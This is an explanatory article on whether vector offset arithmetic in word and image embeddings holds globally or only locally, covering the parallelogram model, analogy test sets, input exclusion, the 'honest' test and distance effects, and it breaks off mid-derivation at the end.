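# Offset Arithmetic in Embedding Spaces: Does It Hold Globally or Only Locally?

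## What is offset arithmetic, and what would it mean for it to hold globally?

Offset arithmetic answers analogy questions by adding and subtracting embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained language or image model assigns to words or images. Each embedding is a point in a space with one dimension per number, often 300 for words. Subtracting the embedding of *man* from the embedding of *woman* gives an offset, the step from *man* to *woman*. In many word embeddings, adding this offset to *king* gives a point near *queen*. This example, written king − man + woman ≈ queen, made the subject known.

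The formula suggests a much broader claim, that male and female words differ by one fixed offset, which is the same for monarchs as for actors or cattle. Researchers have argued since 2014 over how much of this claim the evidence supports, partly because the claim has several versions and different observations would confirm or refute each one.

"Near" in this field usually refers to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

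cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Doubling the length of either vector does not change the value.

Most of the classic experiments used embeddings from two programs, word2vec and GloVe, which both learn from how often words appear near each other in a large body of text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec in two variants. Skip-gram goes through the text one word at a time and adjusts the vectors so that the current word better predicts its neighbors, while "continuous bag-of-words" averages the neighbors' vectors to predict the word in the middle. The predicted probability rises with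 the inner product of two vectors, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. GloVe starts by counting co-occurrences. If word i appears X times within a few words of word j, GloVe fits vectors so that wᵢ · wⱼ, plus a constant for each word, is as close as possible to log X. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related quantity, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the log of the ratio between how often two words co-occur and how often they would by chance. Neither program is trained on analogies, so we need a separate explanation for why analogies appear as consistent offsets in their embeddings.

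### From animal names to word vectors

Psychologists proposed the arithmetic forty years before word2vec. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) used a map of 30 mammals that Nancy Henley had published in 1969. Henley had asked people to rate the difference between each pair of animals from 0 to 10, then used a scaling program to turn the ratings into positions along three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness. Rumelhart and Abrahamson assumed that every problem A : B :: C : ? has an ideal answer at the point I = C + B − A, and that people are less likely to choose an option the farther it is from I. The points A, B, C and I are the corners of a parallelogram. Under this parallelogram model, an analogy written a:a*::b:b* in current notation has equal offsets a* − a and b* − b. As a toy example, they placed eight kinship terms at the corners of a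 cube, with *son* at (0, 0, 0). For son : daughter :: uncle : ?, the sum is (1, 1, 1), the position of *aunt*.

They then tested the model on students. In the first experiment, 35 people ranked four options for each of 30 animal analogies, and the option closest to the ideal point received 70.9% of the first choices, where guessing would give 25%. The second experiment bears more directly on whether a step works the same everywhere. If only the ideal point matters, students should give the same answers to two unrelated analogies that lead to the same point, such as gorilla : deer :: bear : ? and beaver : sheep :: dog : ?. The answers of 44 students agreed roughly but not fully. The summed chi-square, which measures the mismatch, was 109.7 on 60 degrees of freedom. A mismatch that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, although a few comparisons account for much of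 it. Rumelhart and Abrahamson took this as support "to a first order of approximation". They also wrote that the model was not general, because some relations do not fit a map at all. For example, the word *animal* has no sensible place among Henley's mammals.

The model attracted little attention until embeddings provided vectors for a whole vocabulary. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig applied the same sum to vectors from a neural language model, in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. With their largest vectors, they correctly answered 39.6% of a set of grammatical analogies, where guessing would get a small fraction of one percent right. The word2vec paper, published the same year, reported faster training and better scores.

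Psychologists have since tested whether the parallelogram describes how people complete analogies. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, in *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), found that it predicted people's most common answers fairly well, but that a simpler rule, which picks a word close to one of the given terms, generally predicted the full range of answers better. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave the same problems to large language models. Judges rated the models' answers above the human ones, and the models' answers also fit parallelograms better. So human answers probably fit the parallelogram poorly in part because people often give the first word that comes to mind. This supports the parallelogram as an account of what makes an analogy good, but it leaves open whether a single offset works for every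 pair in a relation.

### The standard rule, worked with numbers

Given a, a* and b, the standard rule is to return the word x that maximizes

cos(x, a* − a + b)

over the whole vocabulary except a, a* and b. Mikolov and colleagues mention this input exclusion only in a parenthesis, though in real embeddings a great deal hangs on it.

In a made-up two-dimensional space with five words, the offset *woman* − *man* is (1, 2) − (1, −2) = (0, 4). Adding it to *king* gives the target (4, −2) + (0, 4) = (4, 2).

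| Word | Embedding | Cosine with the target (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| man | (1, −2) | 0.00 |
| woman | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| king | (4, −2) | 0.60 |
| throne | (5, 0) | 0.89 |
| queen | (4, 1.5) | 0.99 |

The rule returns *queen*, even though *queen* is not exactly at the target. The offset queen − king is (0, 3.5), which has the same direction as woman − man but is shorter.

The length of the offset matters even though the standard rule uses cosines. The cosine ignores how far x and the target lie from the origin, but the length of the offset still affects where the target falls. Suppose *man* and *woman* stood half as far apart, at (1, −1) and (1, 1). The target would then be (4, 0), and the rule would return *throne*, with a cosine of 1.00 against 0.94 for *queen*. Another rule ignores the offset's length by maximizing cos(x − b, a* − a), which compares the step from b to x with the step from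 a to a*. In the altered example it still returns *queen*, with a cosine of 1.00 against 0.89 for *throne*. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) supplies code for both rules but reports results for the standard one, as most papers do.

### Two test sets

Most of the published scores come from two collections of questions. Mikolov and colleagues released the older one, now known as the Google analogy set, with word2vec. It has 8,869 semantic questions in five types, such as capitals, currencies, and male and female words, and 10,675 grammatical questions in nine types, such as *big* to *bigger* or *mouse* to *mice*. They wrote lists of word pairs by hand and joined the pairs into questions, so a list of 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. Only an exact match counts as correct,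 so synonyms count as errors. Skip-gram with 640-dimensional vectors correctly answered 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the grammatical ones.

An average over this set can mislead. Gladkova and colleagues point out that two of its categories cover the same relation, country and capital, and together make up 56.72% of the semantic questions. In the one earlier study they found that reported each category separately, accuracy ran from 10.53% to 99.41%. Their own collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, ten relations from each of four types:

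- inflection (*student* to *students*)
- derivation (*able* to *unable*)
- dictionary relations such as synonyms, opposites and parts of wholes
- encyclopedic facts (*Athens* to *Greece*, *dog* to *bark*)

When a BATS question has several good answers, any of them counts as correct. The original count is 99,200 questions, but later users report 98,000, which is the number you get by matching each pair with the 49 others in its relation.

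GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google set scored 28.5% on BATS. They did fairly well on inflection, but only three of the ten derivational relations reached 20%, and dictionary relations did badly as a group. The drop shows a failure of offset arithmetic, but it doesn't prove that the embeddings lack most relations. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) cites work in which a method that learns from many example pairs recovered some relations that the standard rule had missed. Those relations were therefore in the embeddings, which suggests that some relations are not fixed offsets.

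### The global claim and its weaker form

Let a relation be a set of pairs (b, b*), for instance every country with its capital. Offset arithmetic holds globally for that relation if there is one vector r such that

b* ≈ b + r for every pair (b, b*) in the relation.

A single r, fixed in advance, must work for every pair in the relation. If each pair could have its own r, the claim would be trivial, since r = b* − b always works. When the claim is true, any pair can serve as the example for any other, because a* − a and b* − b are both close to r, so the four vectors approximately form a parallelogram. Conversely, if every two pairs in the relation form an exact parallelogram, all the offsets are equal, and r is their common value.

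The approximation b* ≈ b + r is good if the error, b* − (b + r), is small compared with both r and the gap between b* and the other words. Analogy scores apply a much looser standard, because they count an answer as correct whenever no other candidate ranks above b*. In the five-word example, with the original offset of (0, 4), *queen* could sit anywhere between (4, 0) and about (4, 5.3) and still be the top-ranked answer, so its offset from *king* could be anywhere from 2 to about 7.3 units long. A real vocabulary has far more candidates, which leaves less room for error, but a correct answer still does not establish that b* ≈ b + r.

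A weaker version of the claim keeps the direction and gives up the length:

b* − b ≈ α r, with a positive number α that may differ from pair to pair.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, define both versions for image models. They call the version with one shared vector additive linearity and the version with a shared direction directional linearity. Their formal definition of directional linearity lets α be any real number, so it admits a pair whose offset points backwards, but the cosine measure they use in practice penalizes such a pair. The difference between the versions matters for offset arithmetic because a shared direction gives the direction from a country to its capital but not the distance. The standard rule takes the distance from the example pair.

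The 1973 model required offsets to match in both length and direction, as Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) note in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, whereas the cosine between offsets compares only direction. Chen et al. tested cosine and a measure that included length against people's ratings of how similar two relations are, and neither did better on every type of relation. Cosine did best on pairs like *farmer* and *tractor*, while the measure that included length did better on opposites. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, treat direction as the quantity of interest, as does much of the later literature. "Linear" in recent papers therefore often means the weaker claim that offsets match in direction, whether or not they match in length.

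### Three meanings of "only local"

Critics and defenders alike say that offset arithmetic works "locally", and they do not all mean the same thing.

"Local" sometimes refers to the distance between the question word b and its answer b*. In this sense, the method succeeds when b* lies close to b and fails when it lies far away, whatever the relation. A fall in accuracy as the cosine between b and b* falls would support this view, and Rogers and colleagues looked for one by sorting BATS questions into bins by similarity. Such a fall would not by itself refute a global offset, because a rule that searches near b will find nearby answers even if the offset is wrong. Testing that also requires measuring the offsets directly to see whether they are parallel for distant pairs.

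"Local" can also describe where the pairs lie relative to each other. A regional offset is constant within a domain but differs between domains. In the same example, let *bull* be (−4, −1) and *cow* (−1, −1), with *stallion* at (−4, −3) and *mare* at (−1, −3). Both animal offsets are (3, 0), so the analogy from cattle to horses holds exactly. But (3, 0) is at right angles to the human offset (0, 4), and adding the human offset to *bull* gives (−4, 3), which is far from *cow*.

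The evidence for a regional offset therefore comes from comparing two measurements. Sonthalia and colleagues split their images into regimes, such as handwritten digits and pictures of raised fingers, and take a transition like two to three. Within a regime, they average the offsets of all pairs but one and compute the cosine between that average and the offset of the remaining pair. Across regimes, they compute the cosines between the average offset in one regime and the offsets in the other. Cosines that are high within regimes but no higher across them than for random pairs indicate a regional offset. If both are high, the direction is global. The regimes have to be defined independently of the offsets, as digits and fingers are, because an analyst who sorted pairs by the direction of their offsets would find regions in any data.

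The remaining meaning is geometric. The embeddings may lie on a curved surface, which a straight step follows closely only over a short distance (the tangent approximation). On a circle of radius 1, a straight step of length 0.1 along the tangent ends 0.005 away from the circle, while a step of length 1 ends 0.41 away. For short steps, the error grows roughly with the square of the step length. If the relation is a rotation by the same fixed angle for every pair, the cosine between the offsets of two pairs equals the cosine of the angle between their starting points, which is 0.98 at 10 degrees, 0.5 at 60 and zero at 90. No single vector r can therefore express the relation, even though it is the same rotation everywhere on the circle.

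If the embeddings lie on a curved surface, offsets should agree gradually less as pairs lie farther apart, whereas regional offsets should agree within each region and change abruptly at its edge. Flattening the curved surface around a suitable point should also make the offset constant again. Sonthalia and colleagues cite such a result for CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. After projection onto a tangent space, its embeddings approximately fit the version with one shared vector. Analysts introduce some curvature themselves when they rescale every embedding to length 1, a common first step that places all the embeddings on a sphere.

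Data from only two distant clusters are not enough to distinguish a regional offset from a curved surface, because in both cases the offsets agree within each cluster and disagree between them. Distinguishing the two cases requires pairs that lie between the clusters.

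## Why does "man − man + man" return "woman"?

In October 2025, programmers on the discussion site Hacker News argued over the king and queen example. liampulles found it "kind of magic" that subtracting *male* from *king* and adding *female* leads to *queen*. Another user, godelski, replied that the method does not generalize very well, even for gender, and posted eight sums from an online demo at Carnegie Mellon University:

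| Sum | Word returned |
|---|---|
| man − man + man | woman |
| woman − woman + woman | man |
| woman − man + man | girl |
| woman − human + man | girl |
| mother − parent + man | woman |
| father − parent + man | woman |
| father − parent + woman | man |
| mother − parent + woman | man |

In godelski's view, the famous example works because *man* and *woman* are neighbors in the space, as are *king* and *queen*, so "you're just taking very small steps in the latent space".

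The first sum puzzled other readers, because ordinary arithmetic gives (man − man) + man = 0 + man = man. One of them asked what kind of operation could give *woman* instead. danielmarkbruce correctly answered that it was "just plain old addition". The unexpected result comes from another step that the demo performs after the addition.

### From the sum to the answer

Bandyopadhyay, Xu and colleagues built the demo for schools and describe it in *Interactive Visualizations of Word Embeddings for K-12 Students* (2022). It uses 300-dimensional embeddings from fastText, a refinement of word2vec, and covers the 50,000 most frequent words in a mix of Wikipedia text and news stories. The demo adds and subtracts the embeddings of the input words. The result almost never matches a word's embedding exactly, so the demo returns the word with the closest embedding, excluding the input words as the standard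 rule does.

In man − man + man, the words a, a* and b are all *man*, so the offset a* − a is zero and the target is the embedding of *man*. The closest word to the target is *man* itself, with a cosine of 1. Input exclusion removes it, so the demo returns the next closest word, *woman*. For the same reason, woman − woman + woman returns *man*, the nearest neighbor of *woman*.

In woman − man + man, the two copies of *man* cancel, so the target is exactly *woman*. Here the rule bars both *woman* and *man*, and the closest remaining word is *girl*. The sum woman − woman + woman has the same target but returns a different word, and the only difference between the two cases is which words are barred. If this account is right, woman − table + table should return *man*, since the target is again *woman* but *man* is no longer barred.

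The four sums with *parent* are less clear-cut, because mother − parent is not zero and the target is no longer exactly a word. The demo returns *woman* for both mother − parent + man and father − parent + man, although adding father − parent should, if anything, move the target toward male words. It also returns *man* when either offset is added to *woman*. The most likely explanation is that the target stays so close to the starting word that the demo returns that word's nearest neighbor. So although mother − parent + man = woman looks like a success on its own, it is poor evidence of a gender offset, because the sum with *father* gives the same answer.

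This mechanism does not involve gender. In the five-word space that illustrated the standard rule, *man* is at (1, −2), and the permitted word with the highest cosine similarity to it is *king*, at 0.80. In that space, man − man + man therefore returns *king*, even though the offsets from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* are parallel.

### Doubled words and the position of the origin

The sum man + man doubles the length of the embedding for *man* without changing its direction. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so a cosine lookup that excludes the input words must return the same word for man + man as for man − man + man. A lookup by straight-line distance may return a different word, because the doubled vector is twice as far from the origin and may have other neighbors. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use straight-line distance for the demo's lists of neighbors, but for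 sums they write only that the demo picks the closest vector. The explanation of man − man + man holds under both measures, because the target is the embedding of *man* itself and, with *man* excluded, the lookup returns its nearest neighbor.

The two sums also differ in how they depend on the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero. Suppose we add the same vector t to every embedding. All the words move together, and every offset between them stays the same. A sum of embeddings x₁, x₂, … with coefficients c₁, c₂, … becomes

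Σ cᵢ(xᵢ + t) = Σ cᵢxᵢ + (Σ cᵢ) t.

If every word vector shifts by t, a combination whose coefficients add up to 1 also shifts by t and keeps its place among the words. This is true of king − man + woman, where 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and of man − man + man. The coefficients in man + man add up to 2, so it shifts by 2t. In the five-word space, man + man is (2, −4). If every word moves 3 units to the right, *man* moves to (4, −2) and man + man becomes (8, −4), which is where a word at (5, −4) would have moved. Unlike the shape of a parallelogram, the position of man + man among the other words therefore depends on where the origin is.

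The standard rule does depend on the origin when it ranks words by cosine similarity, after computing the target. Adding the same vector to every embedding leaves the target of king − man + woman in the same position relative to the words, but it can change the angles measured from the origin, so a different word may score highest. Subtracting the average embedding from every word, a common preprocessing step, is one such shift. It might give *man* a new nearest neighbor and thus change the answer to man − man + man, although the target would still be *man*.

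### What a repeated-word sum can and cannot show

Sums like man − man + man show that the lookup rule can produce a plausible answer when no offset is involved. They cannot show whether offsets are equal anywhere, because a* − a is zero in every embedding space. Suppose we moved *queen* from (4, 1.5) to (−4, 1.5) in the five-word space. The offset from *king* to *queen* would change from (0, 3.5) to (−8, 3.5) and no longer be parallel to the offset from *man* to *woman*, but man − man + man would still return *king*. The sum would also return a word other than *man* in an embedding where every male-female pair had exactly the same offset.

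For the same reason, these sums do not establish godelski's explanation, since the step in them is zero rather than small. The steps between related words are not small in length either. Fournier and colleagues found that offsets in word2vec embeddings are about as long as the embeddings themselves. *Man* and *woman* can still be neighbors. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are one unit apart, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions they may be each other's closest words. The part of the explanation about neighbors may well be right, but testing it requires sums with a nonzero offset.

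A repeated-word sum is a good control for such a test. If b − b + b, with a and a* excluded as well as b, returns the same word as a* − a + b, the offset was not needed to find the answer.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also report some failures with nonzero offsets. Their demo completes girl : princess :: woman : ? with *prince*, followed by *empress* and *queen*. It fails to get from *stallion* to *mare* with *man* and *woman* as the example, but succeeds with *uncle* and *aunt*. If the offset were global, any pair could serve as the example, so the stallion failure is evidence against a global offset, while the result of man − man + man is not. It is a single case, however, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues explain it differently. *Man* has several meanings, and its one embedding blends the contexts of all of them, so *man* and *woman* may be a poor example of the relation.

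### The honest test

Researchers had examined input exclusion long before the Hacker News exchange by running ordinary analogies without it. Rogers and colleagues called this version of the rule "honest". If the offsets in a relation were exactly equal, the target would coincide with b*, and the rule would return b* with or without exclusion.

Excluding the input words makes a large difference in real embeddings. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested skip-gram embeddings of web text and Wikipedia on the Google analogy set. The standard rule scored 0.60 with exclusion. Without it, the closest word to the target was b in 93% of cases, a* in 5%, and never a, so the typical answer to man : woman :: king : ? is *king*. All other words, including the correct answer, made up the remaining 2%. Rogers and colleagues found a similar pattern with GloVe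 embeddings on BATS, where the rule mostly returned b, sometimes a*, and rarely the correct answer, b*.

Fournier and colleagues ran both versions on BATS with six sets of embeddings. Besides word2vec and GloVe, they used two sets that draw on outside knowledge about words, dict2vec (from dictionaries) and Numberbatch (from a database of general knowledge). The other two sets are the fixed embeddings that the early language models BERT and GPT-2 assign to each token (a word or piece of a word) before processing any context. The scores below are the share of correct answers, averaged over the relations of each type.

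| Embeddings | Inflection, with exclusion | Inflection, honest | Derivation, with exclusion | Derivation, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .686 | .099 | .158 | .005 |
| GloVe | .645 | .224 | .167 | .022 |
| dict2vec | .503 | .001 | .127 | .000 |
| Numberbatch | .360 | .226 | .060 | .029 |
| BERT | .568 | .018 | .288 | .229 |
| GPT-2 | .119 | .019 | .359 | .248 |

Word2vec loses about six in seven of its correct answers on inflection, and dict2vec loses nearly all of them. But Numberbatch keeps well over half of its score on inflection, and BERT and GPT-2 keep most of theirs on derivation. In those cases, adding the offset often brings the target closer to the right answer than to any of the inputs, as you would expect from the textbook picture of a parallelogram.

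The honest score also depends on the formula used for the lookup. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, tested word2vec embeddings of news text on the Google analogy set. Without exclusion, the standard rule's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.21. They also tried a rule that multiplies and divides cosines, choosing the word x with the highest value of

cos(x, a*) · cos(x, b) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001).

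Its accuracy fell only from 0.73 to 0.45. Both methods used the same embeddings and questions, so the gap between 0.21 and 0.45 comes entirely from how the answer is looked up. Nissim and colleagues also report that the most common wrong answer was a*, the second word of the question, while Linzen mostly got b. Both words have a plus sign in the sum, and which one is returned more often evidently varies from one set of embeddings to another.

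Exclusion can also lower a score. Rogers and colleagues give the example snow : white :: sugar : ?, where the right answer is *white*, which the standard rule excludes because it is one of the input words. The problem affects several BATS relations, including those between countries and languages, things and colors, and animals and their young. This probably explains why embeddings from BERT and GPT-2 scored higher on encyclopedic facts in the honest test (.073 and .050) than with exclusion (.041 and .014).

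A failed honest test proves that the offsets are not equal, but they may still be parallel. In the five-word space, halving the distance between *man* and *woman* made the rule miss *queen*, although the offsets stayed parallel. Fournier and colleagues found that real offsets have similar lengths, so failures more often occur because the offsets' directions agree too weakly to move the target away from *b*. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, describe the offsets within a relation as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but still more parallel than the offsets between mismatched words. The honest test counts only whether the right word came first, so it cannot detect a regularity this weak.

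### How exclusion shaped the "man is to doctor" claims

The lookup rule also affected research that used offset arithmetic to look for social bias. A well-known example completes "man is to doctor as woman is to" with *nurse*, and a widely cited 2016 paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues has "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker?" in its title. Nissim and colleagues pointed out that the usual code could not have returned *doctor* or *computer programmer*, the answers most people would call unbiased, because it excludes words that appear in the question.

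Lifting the restriction changed the answers. For man : doctor :: woman : ?, the standard rule returned *gynecologist* with the restriction and *doctor* without it. Replacing *man* and *woman* with *he* and *she* gave *nurse* with the restriction and again *doctor* without it. In the programmer example, the answer changed from *homemaker* to *computer programmer*.

These new answers do not prove that the embeddings are fair. Without exclusion, the rule often returns one of the inputs whatever the question, and Nissim and colleagues mention that it also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with *king*. We can therefore learn as little about bias from its answer of *doctor* as from an answer of *nurse* under a rule that bars *doctor*. Nissim and colleagues object to using analogies to measure human biases in embeddings, but they do not dispute that embeddings contain such biases, and they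 cite other evidence for them.

Nissim and colleagues also found that researchers had chosen which answers to report. Thomas Manzini and colleagues published three versions of a 2019 paper on racial and religious bias. In the first, they accidentally entered their questions the wrong way round, but by looking down the list of top answers, they still found examples that seemed to show the bias they expected. The second version corrected the mistake and gave six analogies. When Nissim and colleagues reran these without excluding the question's own words from the answers, one of those words ranked above the reported answer in five cases.

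The school demo has the same limitation. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give uncle : aunt :: doctor : nurse and uncle : aunt :: strong : weak as examples of cultural bias that students can discover for themselves. The demo cannot return *doctor* for the first or *strong* for the second. A student could try doctor − doctor + doctor as a control. If that also gives *nurse*, the offset from *uncle* to *aunt* did not produce the answer, although *doctor* and *nurse* would still be close in the embeddings.

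### The case for excluding the inputs

One reasonable defense of the standard rule is that people exclude the inputs too. Someone who hears "man is to woman as king is to what?" does not consider answering "king". Linzen grants in a footnote that anyone who understands the task would probably rule out all three words. He replies that a program with this restriction built in may well solve more analogies, but its success is then weaker evidence about the geometry of the space, because part of that success comes from the restriction.

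The reply is sound. Exclusion is sensible in a program meant to complete analogies, and the higher scores are real. When the test is used instead to check whether b* ≈ b + r, exclusion hides the most common failure, in which b + r is still closer to b than to b*.

The comparison with people is also inexact, because people leave out the inputs only when they see that the relation calls for a new word. Nissim and colleagues list analogies whose answer repeats an input, such as cat : animal :: dog : animal and silver : gold :: bronze : silver. Spelling creates more of them, since the past tense of *split* is *split* and the capital of Singapore is Singapore. People have no trouble with these, but the standard rule gets every one wrong because it always excludes the inputs, even in an embedding where the offsets are perfect.

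## Does offset arithmetic work only when the answer is close by?

On Hacker News, godelski credited the success of king − man + woman to small steps. Small steps could help in two ways. Offsets might be more accurate over short distances, as they would be on a curved surface. Or the lookup might find nearby words whatever offset we add, in which case success on close pairs is weak evidence about offsets. The simplest way to distinguish these explanations is to remove the offset and count how many answers are still right.

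### Answering without the offset

Linzen did this on the Google set with several controls. They exclude a, a* and b, as the standard rule does, but look up the word nearest to a different target:

- b alone, which ignores the example pair
- b − (a* − a), a step in the opposite direction
- b + a*, which ignores a

For plurals such as *banana* to *bananas*, the nearest neighbor of the singular noun was the right answer 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which should lead away from the plural, still gave the right answer 45% of the time. High accuracy on plurals is therefore mostly evidence that a noun's singular and plural lie close together.

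Plurals are the extreme case. Averaged over all 14 relation types, the standard rule scored .60, against .24 for the nearest neighbor of b and .31 for b + a*. It beat the controls in every type, and the controls did poorly on superlatives (*bad* to *worst*). The contribution of closeness also depends on how the embeddings were trained. Linzen's main embeddings used a context of five words on each side. With two words, the standard rule scored .53 and the nearest neighbor .11, while with ten words the scores were .58 and .25. The two-word embeddings gave the best evidence of consistent offsets because the standard rule beat the nearest neighbor by the widest margin there, even though its own score was the lowest of the three.

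Linzen also reversed the questions. If Chicago : Illinois :: Sacramento : ? leads to *California*, then Illinois : Chicago :: California : ? should lead back to *Sacramento*. The forward sum misses its answer by (a* − a) − (b* − b). The reversed sum misses by the same vector with the opposite sign, so both are equally far from their answers. If the test measured only how consistent the offsets are, reversal would not change the score, but accuracy fell by .11 on average. For American cities and their states it fell from .69 to .17, partly because a state has many cities but only one counts as correct. That explanation does not apply to well-known capitals and their countries, where accuracy fell from .90 to .53. Across relation types, the change in the standard rule's accuracy correlated at .72 with the change in the nearest-neighbor control, which does not use the offset.

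Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, ran a similar comparison on BATS that included newer models. They entered each word into the model by itself and used the final layer's output as its embedding.

| Embeddings | Inflection, standard rule | Inflection, nearest neighbor | Dictionary relations, standard rule | Dictionary relations, nearest neighbor |
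|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .775 | .394 | .062 | .066 |
| GloVe | .720 | .324 | .060 | .062 |
| ada-002 | .761 | .276 | .097 | .090 |
| Llama 3 | .079 | .100 | .009 | .016 |
| Mistral | .084 | .108 | .010 | .012 |
| OLMo | .094 | .116 | .009 | .016 |

(The paper's appendix describes the control as the nearest neighbor of the question's second word. The inflection scores are much too high for that, so the code almost certainly used the third word, b, as Linzen did.)

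With ada-002, an OpenAI embedding model, the offset accounts for most of the score on inflection. It accounts for even more on derivation, where the standard rule scores .677 and the nearest neighbor .134. On dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites, the offset adds almost nothing in any of these embeddings. With Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo, which are general language models with public weights, adding the offset makes the answers worse. The standard rule and the nearest neighbor both score so low with these models that the final layer probably just embeds isolated words poorly.

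Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017) used a more demanding control in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*. They pooled 152,251 questions from four test sets. For each question, they ranked the vocabulary by closeness to a* and by closeness to b, then kept whichever list put the right answer higher. Choosing the list requires knowing the answer, so the control has an advantage no real program would have. They scored each method by the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. The standard rule beat the control by .420 on named entities such as capitals, .345 on inflection and .106 on derivation. On other word meanings the average gain was zero, though pairs of male and female words did much better than the rest.

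So the offset does help, and for some relations it helps a great deal. But *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (2022) concludes from experiments on the Google set and BATS that the example pair affects the scores much less than closeness does.

### Accuracy at different distances

Rogers and colleagues measured the effect of distance by sorting the BATS questions into bins by the cosine between b and b* and computing the accuracy in each bin. They did the same for LRCos, which replaces the single example pair with a classifier. Given many pairs such as *brother* and *sister*, the classifier learns what the second members have in common. LRCos then searches for a word that is close to *king* and belongs to the class of words for women.

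| Cosine between b and b* | Share of questions, GloVe (%) | GloVe, standard rule (%) | GloVe, LRCos (%) | word2vec, standard rule (%) | word2vec, LRCos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 14.0 | 12.1 | 36.7 | 1.9 | 19.1 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15.9 | 17.3 | 47.9 | 6.3 | 43.2 |
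| 0.5–0.6 | 14.0 | 29.7 | 63.5 | 27.2 | 67.4 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 10.1 | 56.2 | 76.4 | 57.8 | 87.3 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 10.3 | 77.3 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 91.1 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 3.1 | 85.5 | 88.5 | 83.5 | 69.6 |

The standard rule usually finds answers close to b but rarely finds distant ones. In GloVe, fewer than a quarter of the questions have a cosine above 0.6 between b and the answer, but they account for about 62% of the rule's correct answers.

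Neighbor ranks show the same pattern. When b was among the ten nearest neighbors of b*, the standard rule was right 53.3% of the time in GloVe. For the 41.6% of questions where at least 90 words were closer to b* than b was, it was right 6.5% of the time. Rogers and colleagues write that nearly 40% of the successful questions had answers within ten neighbors, but their appendix gives 36.5% as the share of all questions. Combining the shares with the accuracies gives about 74% for successful questions, which supports their point more strongly.

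They suggest that distance also explains the differences between relation types. GloVe scored 59.5% on inflection, 26.3% on encyclopedic facts, 10.2% on dictionary relations and 8.2% on derivation. The body of the paper prints three of these as 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08%, which are proportions with a stray percent sign. *Man* and *woman* appear with many of the same verbs, so their embeddings should be close. The suffix that turns *happy* into *happiness* changes the part of speech and therefore the surrounding words, so those two embeddings are likely to be farther apart.

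However, distance cannot be the whole explanation. When the cosine is between 0.3 and 0.4, LRCos is right three times as often as the standard rule in GloVe and ten times as often in word2vec. A method that uses the same embeddings differently can therefore find many distant answers. The comparison is a little unfair, because LRCos learns from many pairs and the standard rule from one. LRCos also does worse as the distance grows, as expected of a method that still prefers words close to b.

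Another of their experiments held the distance between the question word and its answer fixed by always asking for the *re-* form of *marry*, which is *remarry*, and changing only the example pair. Of ten example pairs, *apply* and *reapply* gave the right answer. *Tell* and *retell* gave *betrothed*, *acquire* and *reacquire* gave *fiancée*, and *invest* and *reinvest* gave *marries*. The different answers must therefore come from the offsets, which vary from one verb with *re-* to another.

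### Is the offset too short?

Without input exclusion, the standard rule mostly returns b. Rogers and colleagues infer that adding a* − a usually changes b too little to reach a different word. The search would then stay in the immediate neighborhood of b, which would explain why it finds only close answers. For plurals, they suggest that the singular and plural embeddings are so similar that their difference is almost zero.

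Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, similarly concludes that the two words of a pair are often so close that a* − a ≈ 0. In tests of GloVe embeddings on the Google set, the rule returned an input word in 15% to 60% of cases, depending on the setup. In 99% of those cases, the word was b, the answer's partner.

The observation is right, but Fournier and colleagues show that the explanation cannot be right. Offsets within a relation have similar lengths, so a* − a is about as long as b* − b, and adding it to b would give a point close to b* if it also pointed in the right direction. They conclude that the arithmetic fails because the offsets are not parallel enough.

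A little geometry makes it clear how long the offsets are. For embeddings of length 1,

‖b* − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(b, b*).

Even in the closest bin of the table above, where the cosine is between 0.8 and 0.9, the offset is between 0.45 and 0.63 units long, so adding it moves the target well away from b.

Fournier and colleagues also conclude that if b is still the closest word after such a long step, the offset has moved the target into an empty part of the space, where every other word is even farther away.

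### What goes into the score

To see how closeness and direction combine, let oₐ = a* − a and o_b = b* − b. The target is b + oₐ, and its cosine with b* is proportional to

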